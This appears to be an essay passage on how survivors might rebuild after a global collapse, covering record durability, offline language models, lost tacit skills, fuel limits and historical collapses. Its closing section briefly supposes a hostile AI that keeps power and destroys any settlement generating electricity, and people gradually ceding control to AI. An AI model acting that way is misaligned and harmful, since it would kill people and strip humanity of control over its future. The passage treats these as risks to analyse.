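The longest lifetimes claimed for these records are their makers' estimates, and nobody has been able to test the records for more than a few decades. For the first generation after a collapse, how easy a record is to read would matter far more than whether it lasted a million years, so a paper book in a village would be better than any of the discs.

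### Manuals and language models

The best-known manual is *The Knowledge* (2014), in which the scientist Lewis Dartnell explains how survivors could restart farming, medicine, chemistry and industry. He concentrates on ideas that took a long time to discover but are quick to explain. For example, knowing that germs cause disease is enough for a midwife to save lives by washing her hands.

A language model can run on a laptop with no internet connection, and a solar panel could power the laptop. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) takes up about 4 gigabytes when each one is compressed to half a byte. The model could adapt its advice to local materials or suggest why a batch of soap had failed. The virology test described earlier suggests that models can hold some practical knowledge that textbooks leave out.

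But a model can also give a wrong answer confidently, which would be dangerous if survivors asked which mushrooms were safe to eat. They could check the answer against a book if they had one. The laptop would probably fail within a couple of decades, so they would have to copy out the most useful answers by hand while it still worked.

### Skills that records don't hold

None of these stores can pass on the judgement a person develops by doing a job for years. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found that no laboratory he studied had built a new kind of laser from written instructions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

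The United States had a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. It stopped production in 1989, kept few records, and lost most of the experienced staff. When engineers tried to make Fogbank again in the 2000s, the new material didn't work properly. They discovered that an impurity in the old ingredients had been essential, and that modern purification was removing it. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so even thorough notes might have left it out.

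Still, the engineers did solve the problem, with several years of work and well-equipped laboratories. Survivors might have to rediscover hundreds of such details without that time or equipment. Simple technologies would be much easier to recover. A potter who ruins ten pots can try again the next day, but a chip factory needs thousands of steps to work at once.

### Would survivors rebuild industry?

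Lawrence (2023), in *Civilisation Resilience*, asks whether people could industrialise again without easy access to fossil fuels, minerals and chemicals. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in 1964 that an intelligent species gets only one chance at advanced technology, because it uses up the coal, oil and rich ores it would need for a second.

The argument about ores is the weaker part. Much of the metal already mined is still in buildings, cars and cables, and it is far purer than any ore. Steel rusts, but survivors could collect copper and aluminium for a very long time.

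Fuel is a more serious problem. Early British industry relied on coal near the surface, and much of the coal that was easiest to reach is gone. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill expects civilisation to recover from even a very severe collapse, but he treats the loss of accessible coal as an important reason for doubt. He therefore sees leaving coal in the ground as a kind of insurance. In a 2015 essay, Dartnell pointed out that Brazil makes some of its steel with charcoal, and that people could also use water power and gas from wood, but he concluded that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best.

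A small population would have much more wood per person than we have today. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, or 50 hectares each for 80 million survivors. If each hectare grew 2 tonnes of dry wood a year, each person's share of a year's growth would contain about 1,500 gigajoules, twenty times the energy the average person now uses in a year from all sources. The survivors would therefore run short of labour and transport long before they ran short of wood. At 1.6 billion people, matching today's energy use per person would take all of the new wood.

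People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, so survivors who had lost it could probably invent it again. The industrial revolution happened only once, so it is harder to judge how likely a second would be. But survivors would know that engines and vaccines were possible, and would have broken engines to study. Luisa Rodriguez, who rated extinction as fairly unlikely in her forum essay even with only 800,000 people left, also gives a lot of weight to the supplies and knowledge that would remain.

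MacAskill uses Hiroshima as an example of how quickly people can rebuild. By 1958 the city's population had returned to its prewar level. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and after a global collapse no undamaged country would be left to send engineers.

Past collapses also show that people can lose basic skills for a long time. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2004 that Tasmanians lost several difficult crafts after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because there were too few people to keep learning from the best. Other anthropologists think the Tasmanians stopped making things they didn't need. If Henrich is right, a small refuge could lose skills even with a good library.

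Luke Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) examines hundreds of societies over about 5,000 years. Kemp argues that many ordinary people became freer and healthier after their empires fell. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, because most people can no longer produce their own food and some states have nuclear weapons. Earlier collapses were also regional, so none closely matches a global one.

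Expert opinion also varies widely. The resilient-food model's two estimates of a nuclear war's long-term damage differed by a factor of six. Both depend partly on how well survivors would recover.

A slow recovery may be enough to avoid extinction. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used how long our species has lasted to estimate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. Even at that rate, survivors would have an 89 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 years. The estimate applies to a species spread across several continents, so a few hundred people on one island would be in much more danger until their numbers grew.

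### Recovery after an AI-driven catastrophe

Recovery would be easiest after an AI-enabled attack on infrastructure, provided the attack stopped. Most people would survive the first weeks, the machines might still work, and engineers would remember how to run them. The engineers would mainly need paper manuals and clean copies of the control software, which power companies can store now.

A nuclear war would leave survivors free to rebuild, but only after several years of nuclear winter. The cold might help keep the Svalbard seed vault frozen, but survivors in the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere would probably have working farms long before anyone could reach it.

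An AI-assisted pathogen would leave libraries, tools and scrap metal almost untouched. If it died out with its hosts, the survivors could take whatever they needed from empty cities. Mirror bacteria would be much worse because they could stay in the soil and infect crops, so stored seeds might be useless outside a sealed greenhouse.

A hostile AI that stayed in power would not give survivors the time or freedom to recover. It could destroy any settlement that began to generate electricity, and it would have little reason to spare the archives. Survivors could recover only if the AI broke down, perhaps because it had killed the people who maintained its power stations. They might then be reluctant, with good reason, to trust a language model on an old laptop.

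If people gradually handed over control to AI, there might be no collapse. They would still have the seeds and could still read the books, but neither would give them back the power to decide their own future.
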